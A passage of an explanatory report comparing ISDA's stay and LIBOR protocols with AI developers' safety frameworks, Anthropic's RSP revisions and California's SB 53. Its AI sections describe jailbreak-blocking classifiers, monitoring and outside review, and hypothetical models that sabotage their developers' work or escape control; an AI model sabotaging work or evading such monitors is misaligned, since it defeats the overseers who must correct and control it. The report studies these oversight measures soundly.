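- Britain: Barclays, HSBC and Royal Bank of Scotland
- France: BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole and Société Générale
- Switzerland: Credit Suisse and UBS
- Germany: Deutsche Bank

They signed when the protocol opened on 12 November, and its first part took effect between them on 1 January 2015. ISDA (2015) reports that a wider version, which also covered short-term lending against securities, opened with 21 banks a year after the launch.

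Each dealer gave up rights against the others and gained some time if it got into trouble. The group was small, its members traded with one another constantly, and they answered to regulators who wanted the change. In the United States, regulators had told the largest banks to show in their plans for an orderly failure that they were amending their contracts. ISDA (2014) called adherence voluntary, but a bank that refused would have had to explain its refusal to its regulators.

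### Why asset managers held out

Asset managers had less to gain. A pension fund that signed would give up default rights against the banks, which would keep all of theirs against the fund. The hedge fund body AIMA (2014) told the FSB that managers could not make this concession voluntarily without breaching their duty to act in their clients' best interests. This would hold even if the stay made the whole market safer, because the client would lose protection and get no direct benefit.

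AIMA also feared that the protocol would create two classes of creditor, with some waiting while others left. In the example of the ten funds, a fund that signed alone would be promising to let the other nine leave first. AIMA wanted any stay to come through legislation that covered every kind of financial contract, which suggests that it objected partly to funds having to sign before others did.

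The Managed Funds Association's *Too Big to Default* (2015) makes a fuller case against stays on close-out rights. The association, an American trade body that also represents hedge funds, pointed out that Congress had deliberately protected those rights for decades. It accused regulators of using private contracts to change bankruptcy law without a vote. It also warned that stays could make bank runs worse, which is plausible because a client who expects to be locked in later has a reason to leave a weak bank sooner.

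ISDA and AIMA also disagreed about investors' role in the drafting. ISDA said that investors' representatives had joined the calls about the protocol, while AIMA complained that most investors had only recently heard of the plan and had no chance to comment. Friedman Kaplan, a law firm, reports that the participating banks thought they and their regulators could force everyone else to sign, including by refusing to trade with anyone who didn't.

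### Regulators close the other exits

In September 2017 the Federal Reserve published a final rule, first proposed in May 2016, that barred certain banks from entering into derivatives contracts that lacked the stay terms. The rule covered the American banks whose failure would do the most damage to the financial system, and the American operations of their foreign equivalents. Two other federal bank regulators planned matching rules for the parts of those groups that they supervised.

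Clients had no legal duty to accept the terms, according to Paul, Weiss' *US Stay Regulations and the ISDA 2018 US Resolution Stay Protocol*. But clients that refused had to give up new trades with the covered banks. A client could leave an old contract unamended only if it made no new ones with the same banking group. The deadlines were 1 January 2019 for contracts between covered banks, 1 July 2019 for most other financial firms, and 1 January 2020 for small banks and non-financial companies.

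In July 2018, ISDA (2018) published a version of the protocol for these rules. Clients could instead negotiate with each bank separately, but the Federal Reserve let the protocol include creditor protections that separately negotiated contracts normally could not offer. In return, it required everyone who signed to amend their contracts with every covered bank. Sidley Austin's *ISDA US Resolution Stay Protocol* (2018) stresses that clients could not choose which dealers to include. Clients had asked for that choice, but the Federal Reserve refused because it wanted the whole industry on the same terms.

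The rule also helped the dealers with their own collective action problem. Without it, a dealer that insisted on the stay could have lost clients to a rival that didn't. Once the deadlines had passed, none of the covered banks could offer a contract without the stay.

By 17 November 2026, ISDA listed 33,013 parties to the American version. This number can't be compared directly with the original eighteen banks, because the list counts legal entities and one asset manager may sign for many funds. The wider 2015 version also satisfied the American rule, but investors had criticised it, and it had only 400 parties when ISDA updated its list in November 2024.

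None of the eighteen banks had gone into resolution by the end of 2023, so the protocol was still untested in the kind of crisis ISDA wrote it for. Credit Suisse came close that March, but the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to buy it instead.

### A swap that outlives its interest rate

Even after Wheatley's reforms, banks did little of the borrowing that LIBOR was supposed to measure. In July 2017 Andrew Bailey, then chief executive of the FCA, said the regulator would no longer persuade or compel banks to submit rates after the end of 2021. This meant that LIBOR might end before existing long-term contracts, such as a company's thirty-year swap, expired.

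ISDA's older definitions had a fallback, which was to ask several large banks for quotes if LIBOR was not published. This might have worked for a day or two, but it was much less likely to work for decades, since the banks would have had to keep giving individual clients the kind of estimate they no longer wanted to give LIBOR's administrator.

On 23 October 2020, ISDA (2020) launched new fallbacks. As with the Big Bang in 2009, a supplement covered new trades and a protocol covered existing ones. Both took effect on 25 January 2021. Shearman & Sterling's *Implementation Date for ISDA IBOR Fallbacks Protocol Approaches* (2021) explains that the protocol covered contracts that used ISDA's own definitions, as well as documents between the two firms that referred to LIBOR in some other way. Clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of many swaps, could use their own rulebooks to change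 the trades they handled.

### The fallback formula

For dollar contracts, the formula starts with SOFR, the average cost of borrowing overnight against US government debt. LIBOR covered longer periods and included some compensation for the risk that a bank might fail before repaying. The replacement therefore has to turn overnight rates into a rate for the whole period, and then add something for the missing risk premium:

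Fallback rate = compounded SOFR + fixed spread

Compounded SOFR = [(1 + r₁d₁/360) × (1 + r₂d₂/360) × … − 1] × 360/D

Here r is each overnight rate, d is the number of days it applies (usually one, but three over a weekend), and D is the number of days in the whole period. The spread is the median gap over the previous five years between LIBOR and the compounded rate. For three-month dollar LIBOR, it was 0.26161 percentage points.

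Take a $100 million swap over 90 days, with SOFR at 4.0% for the first 45 days and 4.2% for the rest. Interest for the first day is $11,111, which joins the balance that earns interest on the second day. Ignoring weekends, the result is:

| | Annual rate | Payment for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Compounded SOFR | 4.121% | $1,030,212 |
| Fixed spread | 0.262% | $65,403 |
| **Fallback rate** | **4.382%** | **$1,095,615** |

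A simple average of the overnight rates would be 4.1%, and compounding adds about 0.02 percentage points. The parties don't know the exact payment until the end of the period, whereas under LIBOR they knew it at the start.

With a spread of zero, a firm that had been receiving LIBOR would lose about $65,000 a quarter on this swap if the gap stayed near its historical level. But a fixed spread based on past gaps could also be wrong. If traders expected a future gap of 0.20 percentage points, the official spread would be worth an extra $616,000 a year to a firm receiving the floating rate on $1 billion of swaps, and cost the other side the same amount. Fieldfisher's *The ISDA IBOR Protocol* lists the difference between ISDA's spread and the market's among the factors a firm should consider in deciding whether and when to sign.

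### Sign-up and the end of LIBOR

Before the protocol launched, 257 firms signed it during a two-week early window. JD Supra's *Key Date Reminder*, written shortly before the protocol took effect, puts the number at over 4,800. By 25 January 2021 it had passed 12,000, according to ISDA's *New IBOR Fallbacks Take Effect for Derivatives* (2021). Growth then slowed, and ISDA counted 16,336 parties in February 2025.

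By late January 2021, one signature could amend a firm's contracts with more than 12,000 others, up from 257 at the launch. After signing, two firms that disliked the formula's spread could still agree on something else. ISDA's *Countdown to New Fallbacks* (2021) describes the fallbacks as a "one-size-fits-all safety net". Regulators had recommended that firms put reliable fallbacks in place first, then spend the rest of 2021 negotiating replacements that suited them better.

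Adherence was voluntary, but Chambers' *LIBOR Transition* reports that regulators were urging the firms they supervised to sign. In November 2020, American bank supervisors also told banks to stop writing new dollar LIBOR contracts by the end of 2021.

On 5 March 2021, the FCA announced that all sterling, euro, Swiss franc and yen LIBOR rates, along with two of the less common dollar rates, would end or stop being representative after 31 December 2021. The same would happen to the remaining dollar rates, including the three-month rate, after 30 June 2023. Under ISDA's terms, the announcement also fixed the spreads, so firms knew the whole formula more than two years before most dollar contracts would use it.

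### Contracts that nobody could amend

Protocols were little help with mortgages, or with American bonds whose interest rate could be changed only with every holder's consent. Under the terms of some old bonds, the last published rate would continue to apply if LIBOR disappeared, which would turn a floating-rate bond into a fixed-rate one.

New York passed a law to deal with such contracts in April 2021, and Congress followed in March 2022 with the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act. If a contract under American law had no workable fallback, the Act replaced LIBOR with a SOFR-based rate chosen by the Federal Reserve. It also protected people from lawsuits for using that rate. The Act's spreads match ISDA's to five decimal places, including 0.26161 percent for three-month LIBOR. For derivatives that the parties had not fixed themselves, the Federal Reserve chose ISDA's fallback rate.

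When the panel banks stopped supplying estimates, Britain's FCA used new legal powers to make the administrator publish synthetic rates under the LIBOR name. These combined a forward-looking rate from the new overnight markets with ISDA's fixed spread. Only old contracts could use the synthetic rates, and a December 2021 law confirmed that references to LIBOR in those contracts included the synthetic version. Synthetic sterling and yen rates started in January 2022 and dollar rates in July 2023. The last of them ended in September 2024.

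### The document and the deadline

The two protocols used the same legal method, but they gave firms very different reasons to join.

| | Resolution Stay Protocol | LIBOR fallbacks protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Main cost of signing | Losing a right to leave early | Accepting a spread that might be unfavourable |
| Effect of others signing | Leaving ahead of them becomes easier | One signature amends more contracts |
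| Signatories at launch | 18 banks (November 2014) | 257 parties (October 2020) |
| Next count | 21 banks (November 2015, wider version) | Over 12,000 parties (January 2021) |
| Latest count | 33,013 parties (November 2026, US version) | 16,336 parties (February 2025) |

Replacing LIBOR was mostly a coordination problem, though parties also disagreed about the spread. The stay was closer to a collective action problem, at least for clients, because a firm that kept its exit rights could benefit when other firms agreed to delay using theirs.

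The American rule looks decisive for the stay when measured by the number of parties, but the banks' voluntary step carries more weight when measured by notional value. ISDA said in 2014 that signing would extend stays to more than 90% of the eighteen banks' derivatives by that measure. Some commenters on the proposed rule asked whether the last 10% was worth the trouble.

But the 90% figure overstates what the voluntary effort achieved, because it includes trades that national laws already covered, and the banks had signed under pressure from their supervisors. More importantly, even with eighteen signatures, the part of the protocol on American bankruptcy could not take effect until American regulators issued rules. That part was written for a case like Lehman's, in which the holding company files for bankruptcy while subsidiaries are still operating.

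The industry played a larger part in the move away from LIBOR. More than 12,000 parties had signed ISDA's protocol before the FCA announced the final dates for LIBOR, so that announcement can't explain their decision. Sign-ups more than doubled shortly before 25 January 2021, a date ISDA had chosen itself. Bailey's 2017 warning was still probably essential, because until then firms expected LIBOR to continue and had little reason to agree on a replacement.

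Regulators also needed the industry's documents. The Federal Reserve's rule required the new American protocol to match the 2015 version in substance, apart from a list of permitted differences. Congress adopted spreads that ISDA had worked out with the market. AIMA had warned in 2014 that later laws would probably follow the terms of the first contracts. Clients won some changes to the stay terms, including the right to leave out a mechanism for adding more countries' resolution laws, but they were negotiating exceptions to a text that the largest banks had already signed.

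## AI developers' safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026

AI developers made their safety promises to the public because they had no contracts with one another about dangerous models, whereas firms that signed an ISDA protocol already had contracts to amend. In July 2023 seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised, among other things, to let outsiders test their models, protect model weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy and run) and publish reports on what important new models could do. Nine more companies signed over the following year.

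The White House text specified no capability at which a company would have to stop. Anthropic tried to specify one in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first safety framework. In December, OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework*, which graded models from low to critical in four areas of risk and ruled out releasing any model that still scored above medium with its safeguards in place. Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024, listing "critical capability levels" and promising tests to detect early when a model was nearing one.

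That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. A company that couldn't keep a model below its threshold would not develop or deploy the model at all. Nobody had the job of checking this, and the text set no penalty. Still, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were among those that published frameworks around the deadline. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that twelve companies had one by early 2026.

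### One threshold, step by step

An if-then commitment has five steps. The example here is the lower of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

1. The developer describes a dangerous capability. Here it is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, in making or obtaining and then using weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
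2. It chooses the safeguards that a model with this capability needs. Anthropic calls its set ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3.
3. It tests new models for the capability.
4. If a model has the capability, the developer puts the safeguards in place before release.
5. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer waits.

ASL-3 covers misuse by customers and theft of the weights. Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) still includes an October 2024 plan for stopping misuse in four layers. First, the company vets customers who need looser restrictions, such as safety testers. Second, separate AI models called classifiers check each question and answer while the main model is still writing, so they can stop an answer partway. Third, in a slower check, a model that needs little compute scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model. Fourth, staff look for new jailbreaks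 (tricks for getting around the safeguards) and patch them. To prevent theft, the plan called for more than one person to authorise access to the weights.

The fourth step first mattered in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. In its account of the policy's first years, Anthropic (2026) credits the RSP with pushing it to develop better classifiers. The company has an obvious interest in saying this, but the classifiers cost money to build and run, and users can see them block questions. A framework therefore seems to have changed what a developer did at least once.

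Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May, eight days before the release. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, along with anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that a would-be attacker was more likely to use a jailbreak than stolen weights, and that few employees could steal the weights. That may be right, but a company that expected to miss its own standard would also have had a reason to make this change then.

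### Late reports and missed deadlines

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in October 2024 and found several small lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and the tests in one area were not designed to show the safety margin its policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had added much risk. It dealt with the late tests partly by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

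A more serious lapse came to light in August 2026. According to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's latest disclosures, Anthropic admitted to an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had missed at the time, and retroactively raised its risk rating for the weapons category in the example above, though the rating stayed at "low" or below. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, but for most of a year a customer or regulator reading its policy would have misunderstood what protection was in place.

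Other developers missed simpler promises. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, labelling it experimental, and published its model card, which describes the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI had promised in Seoul to publish a framework. It produced a draft in February 2025 but missed its own May deadline for the final version, which appeared in August. Google and OpenAI defended themselves by classifying their models in ways that put them outside the promise, much as a bank might argue that its code did not cover a particular trade.

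The fullest attempt to measure compliance is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues. They turned the eight White House commitments into a detailed rubric and graded all sixteen signatories on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

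These scores measure only what companies disclose. A company with excellent security could score zero because it keeps its defences secret from thieves. The method also rewards large companies that publish a lot. Even so, a zero is a fair sign that outsiders can't check whether a company has kept a promise, because it has disclosed nothing about it.

### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) with version 3.0, a complete rewrite. It had previously described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would stop if those safeguards fell short. Version 3.0 removed this language. The ASL-3 safeguards stayed in force, so the rewrite weakened promises about future models but not existing protections.

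Anthropic replaced the old promise with two lists, one of what it would do whatever its rivals did and one of what it thought every developer should do. The table summarises both lists as worded in July 2026.

| If AI systems can… | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 safeguards or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
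| replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply ASL-3 safeguards to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection | The same argument, extended to well-funded groups |
| sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Report on the systems' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that they will not do so in ways that make a catastrophe much more likely |
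| automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Research unusual forms of security, log all critical development work, test the models' alignment and improve the search for jailbreaks | Protection against the most capable states and against insiders, including the chief executive |

The gap between the two columns is widest in the last row. Anthropic expects to satisfy the recommendations in the first and third rows but does not guarantee it. For AI that can automate research, it promises to work on security but does not promise to reach a given level before continuing. The recommendation would probably mean Security Level 4 on a scale devised by the think tank RAND, a level meant to stop state-backed thieves. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy reserved a similar standard for its next safety level.

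Version 3.0 also dropped a threshold that models were closer to meeting, and replaced it with a much higher one. Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to set out an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risks. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult.

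Two new kinds of publication were supposed to compensate. The first, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals with target dates, and Anthropic publicly grades its own progress on them. The company says these are not hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method that found at least as many serious jailbreaks as its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties run between April and September. This shows that a non-binding goal can produce work, though Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself.

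Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and must explain in them why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. The reports cover models on sale and some that only Anthropic's staff use. System cards, an older type of document that accompanies new models, describe test results but do not make this overall judgment. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its argument about misaligned models into eight claims, states what might be wrong with them, and includes Claude's own review of the assessment.

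### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement, Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. The thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they were clearly safe. But passing such tests does not prove that someone could use a model to make a weapon. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and developers release stronger models before such studies end. Anthropic had added safeguards when it was unsure, but because of that uncertainty it had only a weak argument for asking rivals or governments to act.

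Williams and Freund also note that if crossing a threshold triggers a pause or very expensive safeguards, the company has a reason to decide that its model has not crossed it. In terms of the compliance condition, vague tests keep the chance of detection low just when the gain from a breach becomes large.

Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. It had expected companies and governments to respond together when models reached dangerous capabilities. Some laws now refer to safety frameworks, but in February 2026 Anthropic saw little federal progress in the United States, where competitiveness had become the priority.

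Finally, Anthropic argued that no company could achieve the strongest safeguards alone. It cited RAND's judgment that Security Level 5, meant to withstand the most capable states' top-priority operations, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. This is a good reason not to promise Level 5, but a weaker one for moving Level 4 into the recommendations, because RAND was describing Level 5. Anthropic has to justify moving Level 4 on grounds of cost and competition.

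Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reports. Anthropic's policy describes a collective action problem in which, if a careful developer stops, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators.

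The strength of this argument depends on the kind of harm. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one unguarded model, so if a rival offers an equally capable model with no classifiers, Anthropic's classifiers protect almost nobody. But each company that runs a model that might sabotage its own developer adds a separate risk. Suppose three developers each run an independent 1% risk of causing a catastrophe this way. The total risk is about 3%, and if one of them stops, it falls to about 2%. Restraint by one company would then be worth a great deal even if nobody followed. Anthropic could answer that its safety research also lowers the other two companies' risks. That is possible, but neither side can quantify the effect.

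### The escape clause

An escape clause lets a developer relax its safeguards if competitors do not have equivalent ones. Anthropic's policy has had some version of this clause from the start. The 2023 text allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor moving so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the much broader version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it did, it would also press the American government to regulate.

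Under the previous version, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could weaken them by pointing to a careless rival. Version 3.0 starts from weaker safeguards and requires Anthropic to strengthen them only in certain situations. An appendix describes two in which it would delay development and deployment, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

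- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, it will delay until it reduces risk at least as much as they do.

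Neither commitment applies when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it is worried about. A third commitment is to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if doing so costs no more than it cost the rival, but this does not require any delay.

Other developers had reserved similar freedom earlier. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 presents some protections as recommendations for the industry, and the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them. This was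 a precedent for Anthropic's division between plans and recommendations, which is much more detailed.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal councils |
| **Who checks** | Outside reviewers in some cases, plus a yearly outside check of procedure | The safety group and a board committee, with outside testers by invitation | Internal councils, with outside testers by invitation |
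| **Who may amend the text** | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The company | The company |
| **If a rival is less careful** | Need not meet its industry recommendations | May adjust its requirements, with public notice | May not adopt some protections |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who hold no shares in Anthropic and can appoint directors. The trustees and the board must both approve a Risk Report if Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models are dangerous too. In other cases they receive the report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it.

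### After version 3.0

Anthropic issued four more versions by July 2026, and none restored the old pause commitment. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could still choose to pause when the policy did not require it. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews and veto the choice of reviewers. The next version revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it had removed material from a public Risk Report, but it also narrowed the group of employees entitled to see the full text from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

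It also revised the threshold for automated AI research, which a company can now cross in two ways. Either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI capabilities are improving at twice the normal rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate squares the gain. If computing power and better algorithms would normally give a ninefold gain in a year, twice the rate would give an 81-fold gain. After July, the second condition no longer applied if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI was making progress much faster than it would otherwise have been.

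This soon proved difficult to measure. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw a private version and, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. On the ninefold baseline, a factor of 1.97 gives a 76-fold gain, and a factor of two gives an 81-fold gain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but said Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

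Zinner reports that on 10 November Anthropic told American securities regulators, in an amended prospectus for its share sale, that it had now met the threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen in current models. A day earlier it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner found no separate notice in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

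Version 3.0 may have made this admission easier. Under the old policy, a company at this level would have had to make an affirmative case that the risks were acceptable. Now it must produce the plans in the last row of the first table, and according to the filing it is still "evaluating the implications". It is also unclear whether the promises to delay apply yet, because they depend on Anthropic having a "highly capable" model or being about to develop one, and the filing did not identify the future models it referred to.

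### Candour or retreat

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite, mainly because it dropped the pause commitment, but became more positive as they studied it. They see three courses Anthropic could have taken if it could not meet its old standards. It could have paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the danger. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why and offered something else. They prefer the last, since they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also value the Risk Reports, because no other leading developer explains in such a structured way why it goes ahead with a model, including one it uses only internally.

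They still list serious drawbacks. A company that breaks a pause commitment attracts far more attention than one that publishes a report admitting to high risk and carries on. Other developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken them without adding new reports. They also argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

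Critics object that Anthropic promised to stop at a dangerous point when that was easy to promise, because the point was years away. The company gained trust, and probably staff, from the commitment, then withdrew it as its models approached the thresholds. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, denies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company ever meant to bind itself regardless of what its rivals did. But he concedes that it was easy to get the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He also writes that he had pushed for the change for about a year, so it was not a sudden reaction to Claude Opus 4.6. Critics can still reply that the company let people rely on the old promise during that year.

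The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some of them now give no weight to any developer's safety promises. In a later post, *Anthropic Risk Report*, he predicts that a developer whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way will change the threshold or otherwise ignore it. He also expects developers to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds missed. On this view, a framework is a rough guide to a company's intentions rather than a rule.

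The dispute reached a wider public in November 2026 with *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. The statement accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff "even as it has quietly weakened its safety pledges". One of the organisers' main charges was that Anthropic had dropped its pause commitments. Signers included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, notes that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible.

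Anthropic announced the February rewrite with a long explanation and a public changelog, so "quietly" is an unfair description. The word better fits some smaller amendments, such as the narrowing of the security standard in May 2025. The signers' larger complaint is that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it. A more careful policy document would not remove that tension. Anthropic's defence of doing both depends on the claim that the world is safer with a cautious developer at the front.

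### Detection, punishment and revision

The frameworks have a mixed record on the five questions asked earlier of any code. Detection has improved since 2023. Anthropic protects staff who report breaches, pays for a yearly outside check of its procedures and has let METR see confidential material. METR has used that access to disagree with Anthropic, writing in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the first report, in February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

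Anthropic controls much of what outside reviewers can tell the public. It had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore could not check METR's conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can require an outside review, though the results may stay private. Otherwise, outside review is compulsory only when a model is highly capable and the public report leaves out important information, and Anthropic judges whether both conditions are met. Anthropic has since announced plans to give evaluators from several organisations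 access comparable to that of its own risk staff.

Punishment is weaker still. When a bank misses a swap payment, the victim knows within days and can sue under the contract. Most people who would die in an attack with an AI-designed pathogen have no contract with the developer, and they may never have been customers who could switch to a safer supplier. A biologist even has a reason to prefer a less careful company if a classifier blocks a harmless question, so the loss of business (L in the compliance condition) may fall on the developer that keeps its promise. Investors did not penalize Anthropic either. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company raised more than $81 billion the day after the November statement appeared, in the largest initial public offering on record. Employees perhaps pose the most credible threat, since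 researchers are scarce and some joined the developer because of its safety promises.

Publishing a framework is easy, and a careless company can copy a careful one's text, so having one is almost no evidence that a developer is careful. Building classifiers or admitting an evaluator is better evidence because it is harder to do, and admitting an evaluator is especially risky for a company with something to hide.

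One developer's commitment also does little to encourage others to commit. Each firm that joined ISDA's LIBOR protocol made joining more useful for the next, whereas a developer that promises to hold back may leave its rivals more customers to win. Anthropic hoped that its example would start a "race to the top", and the spread of frameworks and biological classifiers to other companies gives that hope some support. But companies could take those steps without their rivals doing the same, and none of the leading developers has shown that it would accept a long delay because another had done so.

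Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in under three years, while a signatory to an ISDA protocol cannot change the terms without its counterparties' agreement. Frequent revision is partly sensible in a field where tests become useless within months, and some of the changes made the policy stricter. But Anthropic's board can amend the policy after consulting the trustees, who have no veto, and the company does not have to publish the new text before the day it takes effect. Anthropic could therefore raise a threshold and, on the same day, release a model that would have crossed the old one.

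## Laws that hold AI developers to their own frameworks, 2025 to 2026

Since 1 January 2026, a large AI developer that breaks its own safety framework may also be breaking California law. The state requires each large developer to publish a framework and prohibits it from breaking that framework or misleading the public about following it. Legislators did not decide which capabilities are too dangerous or what safeguards those capabilities require.

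Lawmakers could borrow the companies' rules because the frameworks already existed. California's SB 53 opens with findings that the major developers had made frameworks an industry practice but that some reported too little about their risks, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). No official has to approve an AI developer's framework. Britain's FCA, which also relies on industry codes when it judges currency traders, consults on a code before recognising it and reviews it after three years.

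SB 53 avoids a difficulty that prosecutors had in the LIBOR trials. Breaking the BBA's rules was not itself a crime, so they had to prove a dishonest agreement to submit false figures. Under SB 53, the state can sue a developer over a misleading statement. It can also sue if the developer promised a test and never ran it, regardless of what anyone at the company believed.

### What California requires

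SB 53 covers frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on large developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models were above the computing threshold in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Other companies may well have passed it, but developers seldom publish how much computing they used for training, so outsiders can't be sure whom the law covers.

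A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on how it manages catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon, escapes control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

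The framework has to address ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must describe its approach to each topic, but the statute sets no minimum standard. For example, a company must explain how it approaches outside testing but does not have to hire a tester.

The developer must also publish or submit several other documents:

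- With each new model, it publishes a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders took part.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.
- Within 30 days of a material change to its framework, it publishes the new text and a justification.

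Under the 30-day rule, a developer could raise a threshold, release a model and wait four weeks to publish the change. The report released with the model would have to summarise the tests, so an alert reader might notice the change sooner. But the company may redact trade secrets and security details.

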